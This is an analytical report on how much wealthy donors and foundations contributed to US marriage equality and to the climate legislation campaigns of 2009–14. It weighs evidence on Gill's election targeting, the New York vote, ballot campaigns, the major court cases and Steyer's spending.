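The team kept its targets secret until after the election, so that the targeted politicians could not use the threat to raise money or rally supporters. Publicity afterwards would warn other politicians. Green explains in *They Can't Get Married, But They Can Kick Your Ass*, an extract in Reason, that Gill could also act quickly because he did not need the consent of a large organisation's board. Gill believed that gay people would win lasting acceptance only with Republican support, and his 501(c)(4), the Gill Action Fund, helped to re-elect Massachusetts legislators of both parties who had protected the marriage ruling.

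In 2006, the fund's first election season, 50 of its 70 targets lost, including Carroll. The fund was active in 13 states, and in four of them Democrats took control of at least one legislative chamber from Republicans.

Most legislators keep their seats, so 50 defeats among 70 targets is a remarkable record, but it is unclear how many of those defeats Gill's donors caused. 2006 was a Democratic wave year, in which the party won both houses of Congress, and Gill's team had chosen targets who looked beatable. If 60% of such candidates would have lost that year without any intervention, 42 of the 70 would have lost anyway, and Gill's donors were responsible for eight defeats. At 70%, they were responsible for one. Soskis considers the credit difficult to assign, and he cites no comparison with equally vulnerable opponents of gay rights whom Gill did not target.

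Even a few seats in the right chambers could have been worth the money. In 2009 Iowa's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, and opponents failed to get the legislature to pass an amendment reversing the decision. A legislature with more members like Carroll might have passed it. However, showing that Gill's donations kept the amendment from passing would require a seat-by-seat study.

### New York, 2009–11

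New York offers better evidence because the votes were close enough to count. Gill Action spent $1 million in 2008 to help Democrats win the state Senate, and they did. Supporters expected the new Senate to pass a marriage bill, but it voted the bill down 38 to 24 in December 2009. Several Democrats and every Republican voted no, although the bill's sponsor had told colleagues that a handful of Republicans had secretly agreed to vote yes, according to the New York State Senate's *Gay Marriage Bill Nears the Goal Line*.

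Bill Smith, who had run the campaign for Gill, texted him the result. Gill replied, "That's sad. What's next?" They then set up Fight Back New York, a political committee that campaigned in 2010 against senators who had voted no. Three of them lost their seats to supporters of the bill.

One of the three, the Democrat Hiram Monserrate, was an easy target. The Senate had expelled him after a court convicted him of assaulting his girlfriend, and he lost the special election to fill his seat. Fight Back New York deserves little credit for his defeat. The other two defeats are stronger evidence that the group made a difference, though neither proves it.

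Republicans took back the Senate in the same elections. The Democratic majority that Gill's $1 million had helped elect lasted two years and rejected the bill he cared about. The bill eventually passed in a Republican-controlled Senate.

Andrew Cuomo, the new Democratic governor, made marriage one of his main priorities for 2011. Groups that had often worked separately, including Freedom to Marry, the Human Rights Campaign and the Empire State Pride Agenda, agreed in writing to run a single campaign called New Yorkers United for Marriage. They hired Republican consultants, with money and advice from Singer, a major Republican donor whose son is gay.

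Cuomo's advisers also courted Singer and two other hedge-fund managers, Cliff Asness and Daniel Loeb. At a private meeting in Manhattan, the advisers said that the governor would deliver every possible Democratic vote and asked the donors to win over the Republicans still needed. According to the New York Times report of the meeting, quoted in The New Republic's *The Gay Marriage Vote And The Power Of Money*, these donors could protect nervous senators. Loeb almost explicitly offered that protection in public. In remarks that Towleroad (2011) published, he said that Republicans who voted yes would not be "abandoned by the party" and would find new people willing to support them "on an ongoing basis".

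Soskis puts the cost of the 2011 campaign at more than $1.8 million. *Wealthy New York Republicans Back Marriage Equality Push* (Burroway, 2011) reported in mid-May, six weeks before the vote, that Republican donors had given more than $1 million, about two-thirds of the money raised so far, and that Michael Bloomberg had given $100,000. That implies a total of about $1.5 million at the time, which is consistent with Soskis's figure if the campaign raised roughly $300,000 more in the final weeks, a plausible amount.

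But the law cost more than $1.8 million. Donors had also paid for Gill's $1 million in 2008 and nearly $1.3 million in grants from the Civil Marriage Collaborative to the Pride Agenda's foundation. The three sums total about $4.1 million, assuming no overlap and excluding the 2010 races and Freedom to Marry's staff. That was still small by the standards of national politics, and the law doubled the number of Americans living in states with same-sex marriage.

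The Senate passed the bill on 24 June 2011 by 33 votes to 29, with 32 needed. Four Republicans joined every Democrat but one. The bill would have failed if those four had voted no, or if Fight Back New York's three targets had still been in office and voted as they had in 2009. Some of those three might have changed their minds, as several Democrats who kept their seats did.

The Republican votes are the clearest sign of the donors' influence. No Republican senators voted for marriage equality in 2009, despite private promises, but four did in 2011, after a campaign in which wealthy Republicans offered political protection. Soskis judges it very likely that the campaign was decisive or at least played a major role. Cuomo's part cannot be separated from the money, since his own staff recruited some of the donors. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that lobbying for change in Washington goes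 better when the executive is on the same side. Some senators said they switched because so many constituents contacted them, but that evidence comes from Freedom to Marry's accounts, and senators would be very unlikely to say publicly that they had voted to please a donor.

In *What New York's Gay Marriage Law Reveals About American Democracy*, Kammer (2011) supported the law but was troubled by how it had passed. He argued that if a few rich men could persuade senators to vote for a good bill, they could do the same for a bad one. The donors gave the four Republicans limited protection. Only one was still in the Senate after the 2012 elections. One had retired, one had lost a primary and one had lost the general election.

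### How much the plan caused

Soskis wrote his review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know how much philanthropy had contributed to marriage equality. He relied on published books, articles and evaluations and did not interview the people involved.

He credits the funders with bringing the movement together. He found little sign that the rival groups would have agreed to a formal shared plan without pressure from the Gill Foundation and its partners. They might have started cooperating later as Freedom to Marry grew, but a looser agreement would have been easier to abandon after the next defeat. He also credits Gill and the Haas Fund with staying after losses that could have driven them away.

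The plan's own effect is harder to establish. Freedom to Marry describes its strategy as "responsible for the movement's long climb to success", but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Bridgespan's favourable account relies on interviews with Wolfson and Matt Foreman, a Haas Fund official who had co-chaired the Civil Marriage Collaborative. Several histories of the campaign therefore draw on the same few participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

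Events followed the plan only in part. When the Supreme Court agreed in December 2012 to hear its first marriage cases, nine states had same-sex marriage, close to the ten the plan called for. But lawyers outside the coalition had brought those cases, and Gill had publicly opposed one of the lawsuits as naive. After the court's 2013 rulings, judges legalized same-sex marriage in many states that had seen no large public-education campaign, and the country reached the goal well before the plan's target of about 20 years.

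Soskis leaves open whether this means that the plan mattered less than its creators believed, or that it worked so well that change came faster than they had planned. Polling gives the first reading some support. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 35% in 1999, before Freedom to Marry existed, and it kept rising through years when the organisation was tiny. Some form of victory was probably coming anyway. The donors most plausibly sped it up by defending same-sex marriage in Massachusetts when no other state allowed it, and by winning it in New York in 2011, perhaps several years before the state's Senate would have acted without them.

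## Marriage equality: ballot measures and the courts

Marriage equality did worst in popular votes. Between the 1990s and the autumn of 2012, voters barred same-sex couples from marrying 32 times, according to Gay City News' *Four State Sweep on Marriage Equality*. On 6 November 2012, supporters won in four states. They had far more money than their opponents that year, but they also had more in California in 2008 and Maine in 2009, and lost both times.

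### Two defeats with the larger budget

California's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in May 2008. Opponents responded with Proposition 8, a constitutional amendment to end it. Early polls found little support for the amendment, and the campaign against it underestimated how well conservative churches would organise. That campaign also trailed in fundraising until a desperate appeal brought in many donations. Soskis reports that it eventually raised more than $44 million, while the campaign for the amendment raised more than $39 million, nearly half of which he attributes to the Mormon Church. Proposition 8 passed with 52% of the vote.

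In Maine, the legislature passed a marriage law in the spring of 2009 and voters repealed it that November. Supporters of the law had spent about $5 million and opponents $2.5 million, according to Bangor Daily News' *Gay marriage supporters announce campaign name, manager* (2012). The American Prospect's *Marry Me in ... Maine?* reports, citing the campaign's manager in 2012, that internal polls had put support at 47% six months before the 2009 vote, the same share the law received in November. The spending may have kept support from falling, but it did not raise it.

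| Vote | Raised or spent for same-sex marriage | Against | Result for same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Over $44 million | Over $39 million | Lost with 48% |
| Maine, 2009 | About $5 million | About $2.5 million | Lost with 47% |
| Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington, 2012 | Nearly $42 million | About $11 million | Won all four |

In 2012, Maine's voters approved same-sex marriage through an initiative, and voters in Maryland and Washington upheld new laws allowing it. Minnesota's voters rejected a constitutional ban, which needed a majority of all ballots cast to pass.

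The 2012 totals come from Soskis. The Human Rights Campaign counted $34 million for supporters and $12 million for opponents. Depending on the count, supporters had between 2.8 and 3.8 times as much as their opponents. This was partly because the opponents' largest funder, the National Organization for Marriage, had lost a third of its contributions in 2011. Supporters had also found new donors, including Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who gave $2.5 million in Washington State.

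### From rights to love

Even before Proposition 8, foundations were trying to work out why they kept losing. In a 2005 study funded by the Gill Foundation, 57% of respondents believed that gay Americans did not share their basic values. From 2006 the Civil Marriage Collaborative, the foundations' pooled fund, paid for interviews lasting several hours, focus groups and advertising tests in California. Matt Foreman of the Haas Fund writes in Washington Monthly's *Winning Marriage Equality* (2016) that the first round cost ten times as much as a typical statewide poll and that raising the money was very hard.

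Freedom to Marry hired Thalia Zepatos to rework its message, and in 2010 she and the pollster Lisa Grove began reviewing more than 85 data sets from past state campaigns. The most useful clue came from a poll in Oregon. According to Freedom to Marry, 74% of voters said "couples like me" marry for love and commitment, but only 37% gave that reason for same-sex couples. Another 42% said same-sex couples marry for rights and benefits, and 22% had no answer.

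Campaigns had been arguing for equal rights and benefits because ordinary polls suggested this was their best argument. But the argument reinforced doubtful voters' suspicion that gay couples wanted marriage for different reasons from everyone else, a contrast Foreman describes as "love vs. a better dental plan."

The new advertisements focused on love and commitment instead. They often featured parents or grandparents of gay people, themselves married for decades, who described how they had changed their minds. The researchers also prepared replies to the charge that same-sex marriage would harm children, which had hurt the campaign against Proposition 8. In 2012, the state campaigns could answer a hostile advertisement within minutes with material they had already tested.

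Direct evidence that the new message won votes is thin. In one test in California, a week of advertising designed to create empathy raised support by eleven points, while support in a control county stayed flat. The county that saw the advertising was later the only one in Southern California to reject Proposition 8. But the test compared only two counties, and the researchers measured the gain immediately. Kalla and Broockman reviewed experiments on political advertising and found that early gains tend to fade. *Science* retracted LaCour's study, which had seemed to prove that conversations with gay canvassers could change minds on marriage.

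Political Research Associates (2013), a progressive research group, argued that opponents had also moved away from the messages that won earlier campaigns, while supporters were learning from their mistakes. If so, the supporters' message seemed to improve partly because the opposing message got weaker.

### Early money for promising states

Donations to the campaign against Proposition 8 had arrived late. In March 2012, Freedom to Marry set up a fund to raise $3 million for campaigns in five states that year. According to Windy City Times, it had put $3 million into Maine, Minnesota and Washington alone more than two months ahead of schedule, partly so that the campaigns could buy television time before candidates and super PACs took it. Buying early also secured lower rates and let the campaigns make their case before their opponents did.

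The foundations had started even earlier. Nearly half of the Civil Marriage Collaborative's money for Maine paid for work in 2010 and early 2011, before anyone was running a ballot campaign. Charities used tax-deductible grants for the early persuasion, which was the slowest part of the work, and 501(c)(4) groups took over as the vote approached.

Funders also became more selective. Besides polls, the collaborative now wanted a clear public education plan from each applicant, and Freedom to Marry's own benchmarks included a skilled campaign manager and the ability to raise money. These rules kept donors out of hopeless contests, but they make the four wins harder to interpret. A funder that picks states where most people already support its cause should win more often, even if its advertising has no effect.

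### The Maine evaluation

The Civil Marriage Collaborative commissioned an evaluation of its 2012 grants, with support from the Ford Foundation. The evaluators relied mainly on qualitative evidence and found Maine the most convincing case of the four states. Support there rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011, after a year and a half of intensive public education paid for entirely with 501(c)(3) money. It stayed at about that level until the 2012 vote.

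The evidence is stronger because no ballot campaign ran during those months, so advertisements for or against a measure could not have caused the rise. But the evaluators had no comparison group. They did not follow a similar state that received no grants, and the funders did not randomly choose which Maine towns would get canvassers. According to Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement*, the collaborative paid for polls before and after its public education work "in order to demonstrate cause and effect". Polls of this kind can measure a change in opinion without establishing its cause.

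Third Way, a think tank that took part in the message research, analysed 98 national surveys with the political scientist Greg Lewis. According to Third Way's *The State of Relationship Recognition in 2013*, support for same-sex marriage rose by 16 points between 2004 and 2011, or about 2.3 points a year, with large gains in every region, party and age group they examined. At that rate, support in Maine would have risen by 3.6 points between November 2009 and June 2011 without any special effort. This leaves 2.4 points for the grants to explain, and ordinary sampling error in state polls could account for that.

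The final result makes the case for the grants look even weaker. Ballotpedia's *Maine Same Sex Marriage Question (2012)* gives the official count as 372,887 to 334,723, or 52.7% in favour excluding blank ballots. Support had risen by just under six points between the two votes, while three years of the national trend would have added nearly seven.

The money may still have had an effect. The national trend includes the movement's effect across the country, so subtracting it removes some of the donors' effect. A state that had just voted against same-sex marriage might also have been harder to move than the average one. Bangor Daily News (2012) reported that public polls in June 2012 had put support at 57% and 55%, with opposition at 35% and 36%. Opposition grew by more than ten points before the vote, and it might have grown further without a well-funded campaign.

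Maine's measure would have failed if about 19,000 people had voted the other way. The grants and donations that the evaluators listed for the state total roughly $6 million, though some may be counted twice. A three-point gain would have been enough to decide the result, and Kalla and Broockman found in experiments that contacting voters about ballot measures had an average effect of about that size. The campaign may well have been decisive, but the evaluation does not establish that it was.

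In Washington, by contrast, the measure would have passed without the public education work, which cost just under $1.5 million. The state campaign estimated that this work had raised support by one to three points. Even a three-point gain would have changed the margin by only six points, and supporters won by more than seven. The later campaign may still have mattered.

### Maryland as a test

Maryland failed to meet Freedom to Marry's benchmarks, and Soskis writes that the organisation therefore gave the state no money or staff. But in a press release from the time, Freedom to Marry (2012) reported investing more than $200,000 in Maryland over two years, including money for a radio advertisement featuring President Obama. The press release is probably right, because it describes particular advertisements that the group helped to pay for. The sum was still only about 4% of the $4.6 million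 that Freedom to Marry put into the four states.

Maryland's voters upheld the marriage law anyway, by 52% to 48% in nearly complete results (Common Dreams, 2012). The result was almost the same in Maine, where national donors had invested earliest and most carefully. So the benchmarks were a poor guide to where same-sex marriage could win, and victory did not require a large early investment from Freedom to Marry.

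Maryland is an imperfect test of whether money mattered, because others supplied much of what Freedom to Marry had held back. The Human Rights Campaign funded the campaign. Governor Martin O'Malley lent it his pollsters, chief strategist and main fundraiser, and brought in the Democratic Party's organisation to turn out voters. The campaign also had Freedom to Marry's advice and message research.

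Obama's support may have mattered more than any of this. He endorsed same-sex marriage on 9 May 2012, and the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, did so soon afterwards. Polls then found that support among black voters had risen by as much as ten points. Black people made up nearly 30% of Maryland's population. If they made up the same share of its voters, a ten-point rise in their support would have added almost three points to the statewide vote, more than the two points by which the law cleared 50%.

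Donors can claim a little of the credit for Obama's endorsement of same-sex marriage. Evan Wolfson had met White House officials repeatedly and suggested that Obama describe how his own views had changed, which Obama did. Soskis thinks the pressure at least made Obama act sooner. But many of Obama's voters supported same-sex marriage before he did, so he had other reasons to endorse it.

### Was the change coming anyway?

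In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 42% in 2010, before most of the large donations. The most common reason people gave for changing their minds was that they had come to know someone gay. The journalist Sasha Issenberg, who wrote a history of the campaign, makes the same point in WGBH's *How gay marriage won* (2021), and adds that politicians then had to follow the public. Tim Gill has also called the growing number of people coming out to friends and family by far the most important force, and his view is more credible than the same remark from an opponent because he was the movement's largest donor.

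Support rose especially fast in the five years before *Obergefell*, when spending was at its highest. The campaigns' own polling suggested that at least half of the total shift came from people changing their minds, rather than from younger voters replacing older ones. The Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that support grew fastest in states that had legalised same-sex marriage. Seeing gay couples marry may have reassured people, but states where opinion was already moving quickly were also the most likely to legalise same-sex marriage, so the finding does not show whether legalisation sped up the growth in support or followed it.

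A rough calculation shows how much donors could have sped up a change already under way. If a campaign adds three points to the vote for a measure while support is rising by 2.3 points a year, it brings victory forward by about sixteen months. That substantially benefits couples who can marry sooner, but far less than winning them a right they would otherwise never have had. Winning earlier was worth more if it influenced the Supreme Court, which was about to hear its first same-sex marriage cases. Maine, Maryland and Washington were three of the nine states that allowed same-sex marriage when the court took those cases.

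### The lawsuit the movement tried to stop

In May 2009, six months after Proposition 8 passed, the political consultant Chad Griffin announced a federal lawsuit against it. He had recruited the lawyers Ted Olson, a conservative, and David Boies, a Democrat, who had argued against each other in *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election. With money from the film director Rob Reiner, he created the American Foundation for Equal Rights to pay for the case and publicise it. Griffin wanted a national ruling from the Supreme Court as soon as possible.

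On the day of the announcement, nine gay-rights organisations published a letter opposing a federal lawsuit. They thought the movement had won too few states and too little public support to risk a defeat in the Supreme Court. When Griffin tried to raise money at an event for Gill's donor network, Gill told the audience that the plan was naive. Griffin's side replied that courts should lead public opinion on basic rights and that the state-by-state strategy was too cautious.

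Griffin could ignore the main funders because he had found others. Reiner approached Hollywood donors, including Norman Lear, Steve Bing and David Geffen, who initially gave between $3 million and $5 million. Two productions of a play about the trial raised another $3 million. Olson's firm billed about $6 million, even at reduced rates. Some backers of the state-by-state plan complained that a small group of rich Californians was hijacking their campaign, although rich donors had also paid for their plan.

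The other groups began to cooperate once the case was under way, since they could no longer prevent it but might influence it. The trial judge, Vaughn Walker, insisted on hearing the evidence in full, and the defenders of Proposition 8 had little social science to offer. He ruled against the measure. In June 2013 the Supreme Court held that the measure's sponsors had no standing to appeal, so Walker's ruling stood and same-sex weddings resumed in California. The Court did not decide whether other states had to allow them.

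Griffin therefore won back the largest state but did not get the national ruling he had promised. The disaster his critics feared did not happen, but that doesn't show they misjudged the danger, because the justices avoided the main question on a technical point. A donor deciding in 2009 could not have counted on that. Still, the lawsuit achieved for California what $44 million had not achieved at the ballot box, and at much lower cost.

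The lawsuit also seems to have led, without anyone planning it, to Vice President Joe Biden's public support for same-sex marriage. In the spring of 2012, Griffin asked Biden for his views on the issue at an event held by Griffin's foundation. Biden gave a supportive answer and repeated it on television soon afterwards, and Obama endorsed same-sex marriage three days later. Soskis found no sign that Biden had been planning an announcement, so he thinks Biden probably would not have spoken publicly without Griffin's question.

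### *Windsor* and *Obergefell*

A second case mattered more to the country. Edie Windsor, a New Yorker in her eighties, had married her long-time partner in Canada. When her partner died, the Defense of Marriage Act stopped the federal government from treating Windsor as a surviving spouse, and she owed more than $600,000 in state and federal tax. The leading gay-rights groups told her it was the wrong time for the movement to bring such a case. Roberta Kaplan, a partner in a New York law firm, took the case without a fee and brought in the American Civil Liberties Union.

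While the Supreme Court considered both cases, the main organisations ran a joint $2 million media campaign to convince the justices that the country was ready and that a favourable ruling would cause no backlash. No one can measure whether the campaign persuaded them.

The court ruled 5–4 for Windsor on the same day that it decided the Proposition 8 case. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion emphasised the dignity of same-sex couples, as the campaign's advertisements had done, and mentioned the states that had recently legalised their marriages. Kaplan has suggested that the court might have ruled less broadly if it had not also been considering the Proposition 8 case. She had no reason to flatter Griffin's team, but she was still guessing at the justices' private reasoning.

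*Windsor* required only that the federal government recognise marriages that were already legal in a state. Lower courts went much further, overturning state bans. By the end of 2013, a federal judge had struck down Utah's ban, and couples had more than 40 lawsuits pending in 20 states. By April 2015, same-sex couples could marry in 37 states. Two months later, *Obergefell* extended the right to the rest in another five-to-four decision written by Kennedy.

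Private lawyers had started three of the four state cases that made up *Obergefell*, so the donors' plan did not produce the litigation directly. The strongest argument for the plan's influence is that it helped win acceptance of same-sex marriage from many legislatures, courts and voters before Kennedy ruled. The historian Nathaniel Frank, whom Soskis considers the most balanced chronicler of the movement, thinks this gradual progress helped Kennedy overcome his worry about moving too fast. The ruling was 5–4, so even a small influence on him could have been decisive. But most of the states that legalized same-sex marriage after *Windsor* did so because judges ordered it, and those changes can be credited only indirectly to the donors' campaigns.

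### After the victory

Freedom to Marry and the Civil Marriage Collaborative closed after *Obergefell*, and the ruling still stands. In 2022 Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires every state to recognise same-sex marriages performed in other states. In 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who had denied marriage licences to same-sex couples.

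Voters have also begun to remove the old bans, which *Obergefell* made unenforceable but left in state constitutions. Nevada was the first state to repeal one, in 2020. California, whose voters repealed Proposition 8, followed in 2024 along with Colorado and Hawaii, according to McFall's *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote* (2026). On 3 November 2026 Virginians replaced their 2006 ban with a guarantee of equal marriage rights, according to WHRO's *Virginia voters sign off on all 3 constitutional amendments* (2026).

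When Virginia's amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027, 26 state constitutions will still contain a ban on same-sex marriage. If the Supreme Court overturned *Obergefell*, those states could try to stop issuing licences to same-sex couples. The Respect for Marriage Act would not prevent that, but it would still require those states to recognise same-sex marriages performed elsewhere.

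## Climate: federal lobbying in 2009–10 and Tom Steyer's 2014 campaign

Climate funders lobbied Congress for a national cap on carbon emissions. They turned to Washington much sooner than the foundations behind marriage equality, which left federal work until last, and they spent far more money. The House passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2014 Tom Steyer tried to defeat politicians who denied climate change, but most of the candidates he supported lost.

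### The plan and the money

Six foundations, including the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, sponsored *Design to Win* (2007), a study of what climate philanthropy should do. Consultants at California Environmental Associates asked more than 150 experts which grants would prevent the most emissions. The study put existing climate philanthropy at about $200 million a year and recommended adding about $600 million a year. One of its priorities was cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total carbon emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit and lowers the limit over time. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells spare permits to one that can't.

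The Hewlett Foundation responded in 2008 with the largest grant in its history, a $500 million commitment to help create the ClimateWorks Foundation, according to its *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. The most thorough account of what followed is *Naming the Problem* (2013), by Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol. It cites two journalists who found that foundations committed more than $1.1 billion to ClimateWorks over five years.

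The $1.1 billion was not all for the failed bill, because the plan also covered Europe, China, India and tropical forests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that ClimateWorks and its sister funder, the Energy Foundation, spent much of their money overseas. Skocpol says only that foundations and wealthy donors invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the American legislative effort, more than she thinks anyone spent preparing for the health reform that Congress considered at the same time.

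Some of the grants helped the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council take part in the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance of large companies and environmental groups that went public in 2007. Members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to long negotiations over who would get how many permits. The environmentalists expected that if big companies asked for a carbon cap, enough Republicans would vote for one. That was a reasonable hope at the time, since John McCain, the 2008 Republican presidential nominee, had sponsored cap-and-trade bills.

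### Through the House, but not the Senate

USCAP published its blueprint in January 2009, and the House Democrats Henry Waxman and Ed Markey built a bill around it. Bill Scher describes the bargaining in Washington Monthly. Electric utilities, many of which burned coal, got 35% of the permits free, and the coal industry got $10 billion over ten years for research on capturing its emissions. Oil refiners, which had stayed out of the early talks, got 2%.

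The bill passed the House in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. If those eight Republicans had voted no, it would have failed by 211 to 220, so the bargain with business may well have decided the House vote. The White House also worked hard to win the last votes.

Opponents spent that summer attacking the bill as "cap and tax" and saying it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. Conservative Tea Party activists shouted down Democrats at public meetings. Supporters had prepared little response. A new group, Clean Energy Works, later spent about $50 million on advertisements that promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" but didn't explain what the law would do. In a poll taken just before the House vote, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

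The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Scher reports that 18 Democratic senators came from the top coal-producing states, so the bill could not pass without Republicans. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, negotiated a compromise with John Kerry and Joe Lieberman that included more offshore drilling. Three oil companies agreed to endorse the compromise, and the main oil lobby privately promised not to campaign against it.

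The deal collapsed within days. On 22 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig sank in the Gulf of Mexico, which made more drilling very hard to defend. The same day, news outlets reported that the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, would take up immigration before climate. Graham, already angry that Reid would not deny that the bill contained a petrol tax, withdrew on 24 April. No other Republican replaced him, and Reid gave up on the bill in July.

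### Why it failed

Skocpol blames the increasingly radical Republican Party for the defeat and the environmentalists for failing to prepare for it. USCAP had put its effort into a bargain among insiders. When the bargain came under attack, the campaign had no strong network of local groups to press legislators to pass the bill.

She also thinks the bargain favored the companies. A company could negotiate for free permits inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no such alternative and needed a deal more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions.

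Skocpol's main evidence is a comparison with health reform, which was debated under the same president, during the same recession and Tea Party protests, but became law in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, community groups and consumer organisations, supported the reform. Each member of its steering committee had to commit two staff and at least $500,000 in money or other resources. After Republicans won a Massachusetts Senate seat in January 2010, the coalition's local groups pressed frightened Democrats to pass the bill anyway. Climate campaigners also had paid organisers in many states, but Skocpol found that they spent most of their budget for public campaigning on mass advertising.

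The comparison with health reform is useful but weaker than it looks, because health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, and did. Local activists only had to hold together a party that had wanted the law for decades. A climate coalition of the same size would have had to persuade coal-state Democrats, Republicans, or both. The Washington insiders whom Skocpol interviewed about health reform also dismissed the health coalition's importance, though they may have had reasons to prefer an account that credited insiders like themselves.

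Michael Grunwald, one of Skocpol's critics, argued in Time that no strategy could have found 60 Senate votes in 2009. Environmental causes tend to lose support when the economy is weak, and cap-and-trade would have raised energy bills. He quoted George Voinovich, then a Republican senator, on his party's approach: "If Obama was for it, we had to be against it." Skocpol accepts that a better economy would have helped but points out that the House passed the bill despite the recession.

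Eric Pooley, who had written a book on the campaign and then joined EDF, replied in Grist, an environmental magazine, that the strategy was sound but poorly executed. He argued that USCAP was supposed to be one part of a wider coalition, and that there was no time to build a mass movement before the political opening closed. EDF had helped to lead USCAP, so he had a stake in defending it. But he also conceded that many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out of the fight because the bill did not excite them, which supports Skocpol's argument. The free permits that brought in the utilities had made the bill less attractive to the people most likely to campaign for it.

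Joe Romm, a climate blogger at the Center for American Progress, mainly blamed the filibuster. The Senate can pass some budget legislation by simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation. According to Romm's reply in Grist, which draws on Pooley's book, Reid told EDF's president and the head of Duke Energy in March 2009 that he might use reconciliation for the climate bill, and they talked him out of it. The Duke executive thought the 60-vote requirement would ensure that the bill suited his company. If the account is right, donors had helped fund a coalition whose members argued against the easiest way to pass the bill.

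Reid might not have had the votes for that route anyway. Skocpol noted in her reply in Grist that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. Scher puts the number at 26 out of a caucus of 58. With only 32 left, Reid would have needed at least 18 of the 26 to change their position. Some probably would have, since the 26 included reliable liberals, and senators could oppose using reconciliation but support the bill itself. Still, it is hard to see this as a simple mistake that a better-run campaign would have avoided.

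Writing in Grist, David Roberts, a journalist who had followed the bill closely, agreed with Skocpol that Republican radicalisation was the main cause of the bill's failure and that supporters had confused favourable polls with organised support. But he thought the bill would have passed if the recession had come at another time or if there had been no filibuster, and that everyone would then be praising USCAP's strategy.

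Roberts is probably closest to the truth. The campaign had the president's support, but it threatened some of the country's best-organised industries. Although USCAP was a broad coalition, it could not win over Republican senators, whose voters and donors had begun to punish compromise. More local organising would have helped the campaign withstand the summer of 2009, but it is very doubtful that it could have produced 60 votes.

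### Steyer's seven races

Steyer decided to work on elections instead. He had some early encouragement in 2013. He put $8 million into the Virginia governor's race, where his advertisements called the Republican, Ken Cuccinelli, a climate change denier, and Cuccinelli lost. He also spent about $1 million helping Markey win a Senate seat in Massachusetts. A smaller effort in a Washington State legislative race failed.

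For 2014, Tom Steyer's group NextGen Climate announced a budget of $100 million and a list of seven Republican targets. Its chief strategist, Chris Lehane, said the aim was to prove that climate change could work as a "wedge issue", according to HuffPost's *Tom Steyer Claims Success In Very Expensive Effort* (2014). A wedge issue pulls voters away from the party they would otherwise support.

Accounts of what he spent differ because they count different things:

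| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $57 million | NextGen's reported spending up to 25 October 2014 |
| $65 million | NextGen's spending on congressional and state races, as reported after the election |
| $66.9 million | Steyer's own gifts to NextGen's super PAC over two years, up to 25 October |
| About $74 million | All disclosed political gifts by Steyer and his wife, Kat Taylor, in the election cycle |

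The $65 million figure comes from The Hill's *Half-victory for climate billionaire* (2014), and the other three come from FactCheck.org's *NextGen Climate Action* (2014). The figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The total excludes any undisclosed gifts to NextGen's 501(c)(4). Some of the money went to other Democratic groups, including $5.5 million to a super PAC that worked to keep the party's Senate majority.

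NextGen had hoped to be more than one man's project, but by late October Steyer had given the super PAC more than it had reported spending in total. The Los Angeles Times' *Tom Steyer was biggest of mega-donors, analysis shows* put him far ahead of the second-largest individual donor, Michael Bloomberg, who gave $27.7 million.

| Race | Republican target | Result for NextGen | Approximate margin (points) |
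|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Senate | Terri Lynn Land | Won | 13 |
| Pennsylvania, governor | Tom Corbett | Won | 10 |
| New Hampshire, Senate | Scott Brown | Won | 3 |
| Florida, governor | Rick Scott | Lost | 1 |
| Colorado, Senate | Cory Gardner | Lost | 2 |
| Maine, governor | Paul LePage | Lost | 5 |
| Iowa, Senate | Joni Ernst | Lost | 8 |

The margins suggest that Steyer's money changed very little in the seven races, three of which his candidates won. Based on the effects of past television advertising, even an extreme advertising lead would have moved the margins by only two or three points, far too little to explain the wins in Michigan and Pennsylvania. New Hampshire is the only win where the spending might have come close to deciding the result. Florida and Colorado were close enough for a large campaign to decide, but NextGen's candidates lost both. Three wins was still not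 a terrible record for a year in which Republicans gained seats almost everywhere. Tim Gill's donors had the advantage of a Democratic wave in 2006.

Unlike Gill, who had secretly targeted obscure state legislators, Steyer publicly named his targets six months ahead. They were well-known politicians in expensive races that both parties and the Koch network were already contesting.

### Did voters care about climate change?

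Pollsters in two of the states where NextGen's candidates won thought climate change had played no part. Terry Madonna, who ran a Pennsylvania poll, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Tom Steyer gets little payoff for millions spent on green issues* that Steyer's impact on the race there was "Zero. None. Zero" and that climate change had never come up. Andrew Smith, a pollster at the University of New Hampshire, did not think anybody in that state had paid attention to global warming. Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Corbett, was unpopular and would probably have lost without Steyer's involvement.

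Most voters told pollsters they supported action on climate change, but they tended to rank it below other concerns. Steyer's strategists admitted it was not a leading issue, and many of their advertisements were about other issues. In Colorado, NextGen's heavy television advertising emphasised abortion rights. Floyd Ciruli, an independent pollster there, thought the ads were "probably a net negative" because opponents were already mocking the Democratic senator, Mark Udall, for talking about little else.

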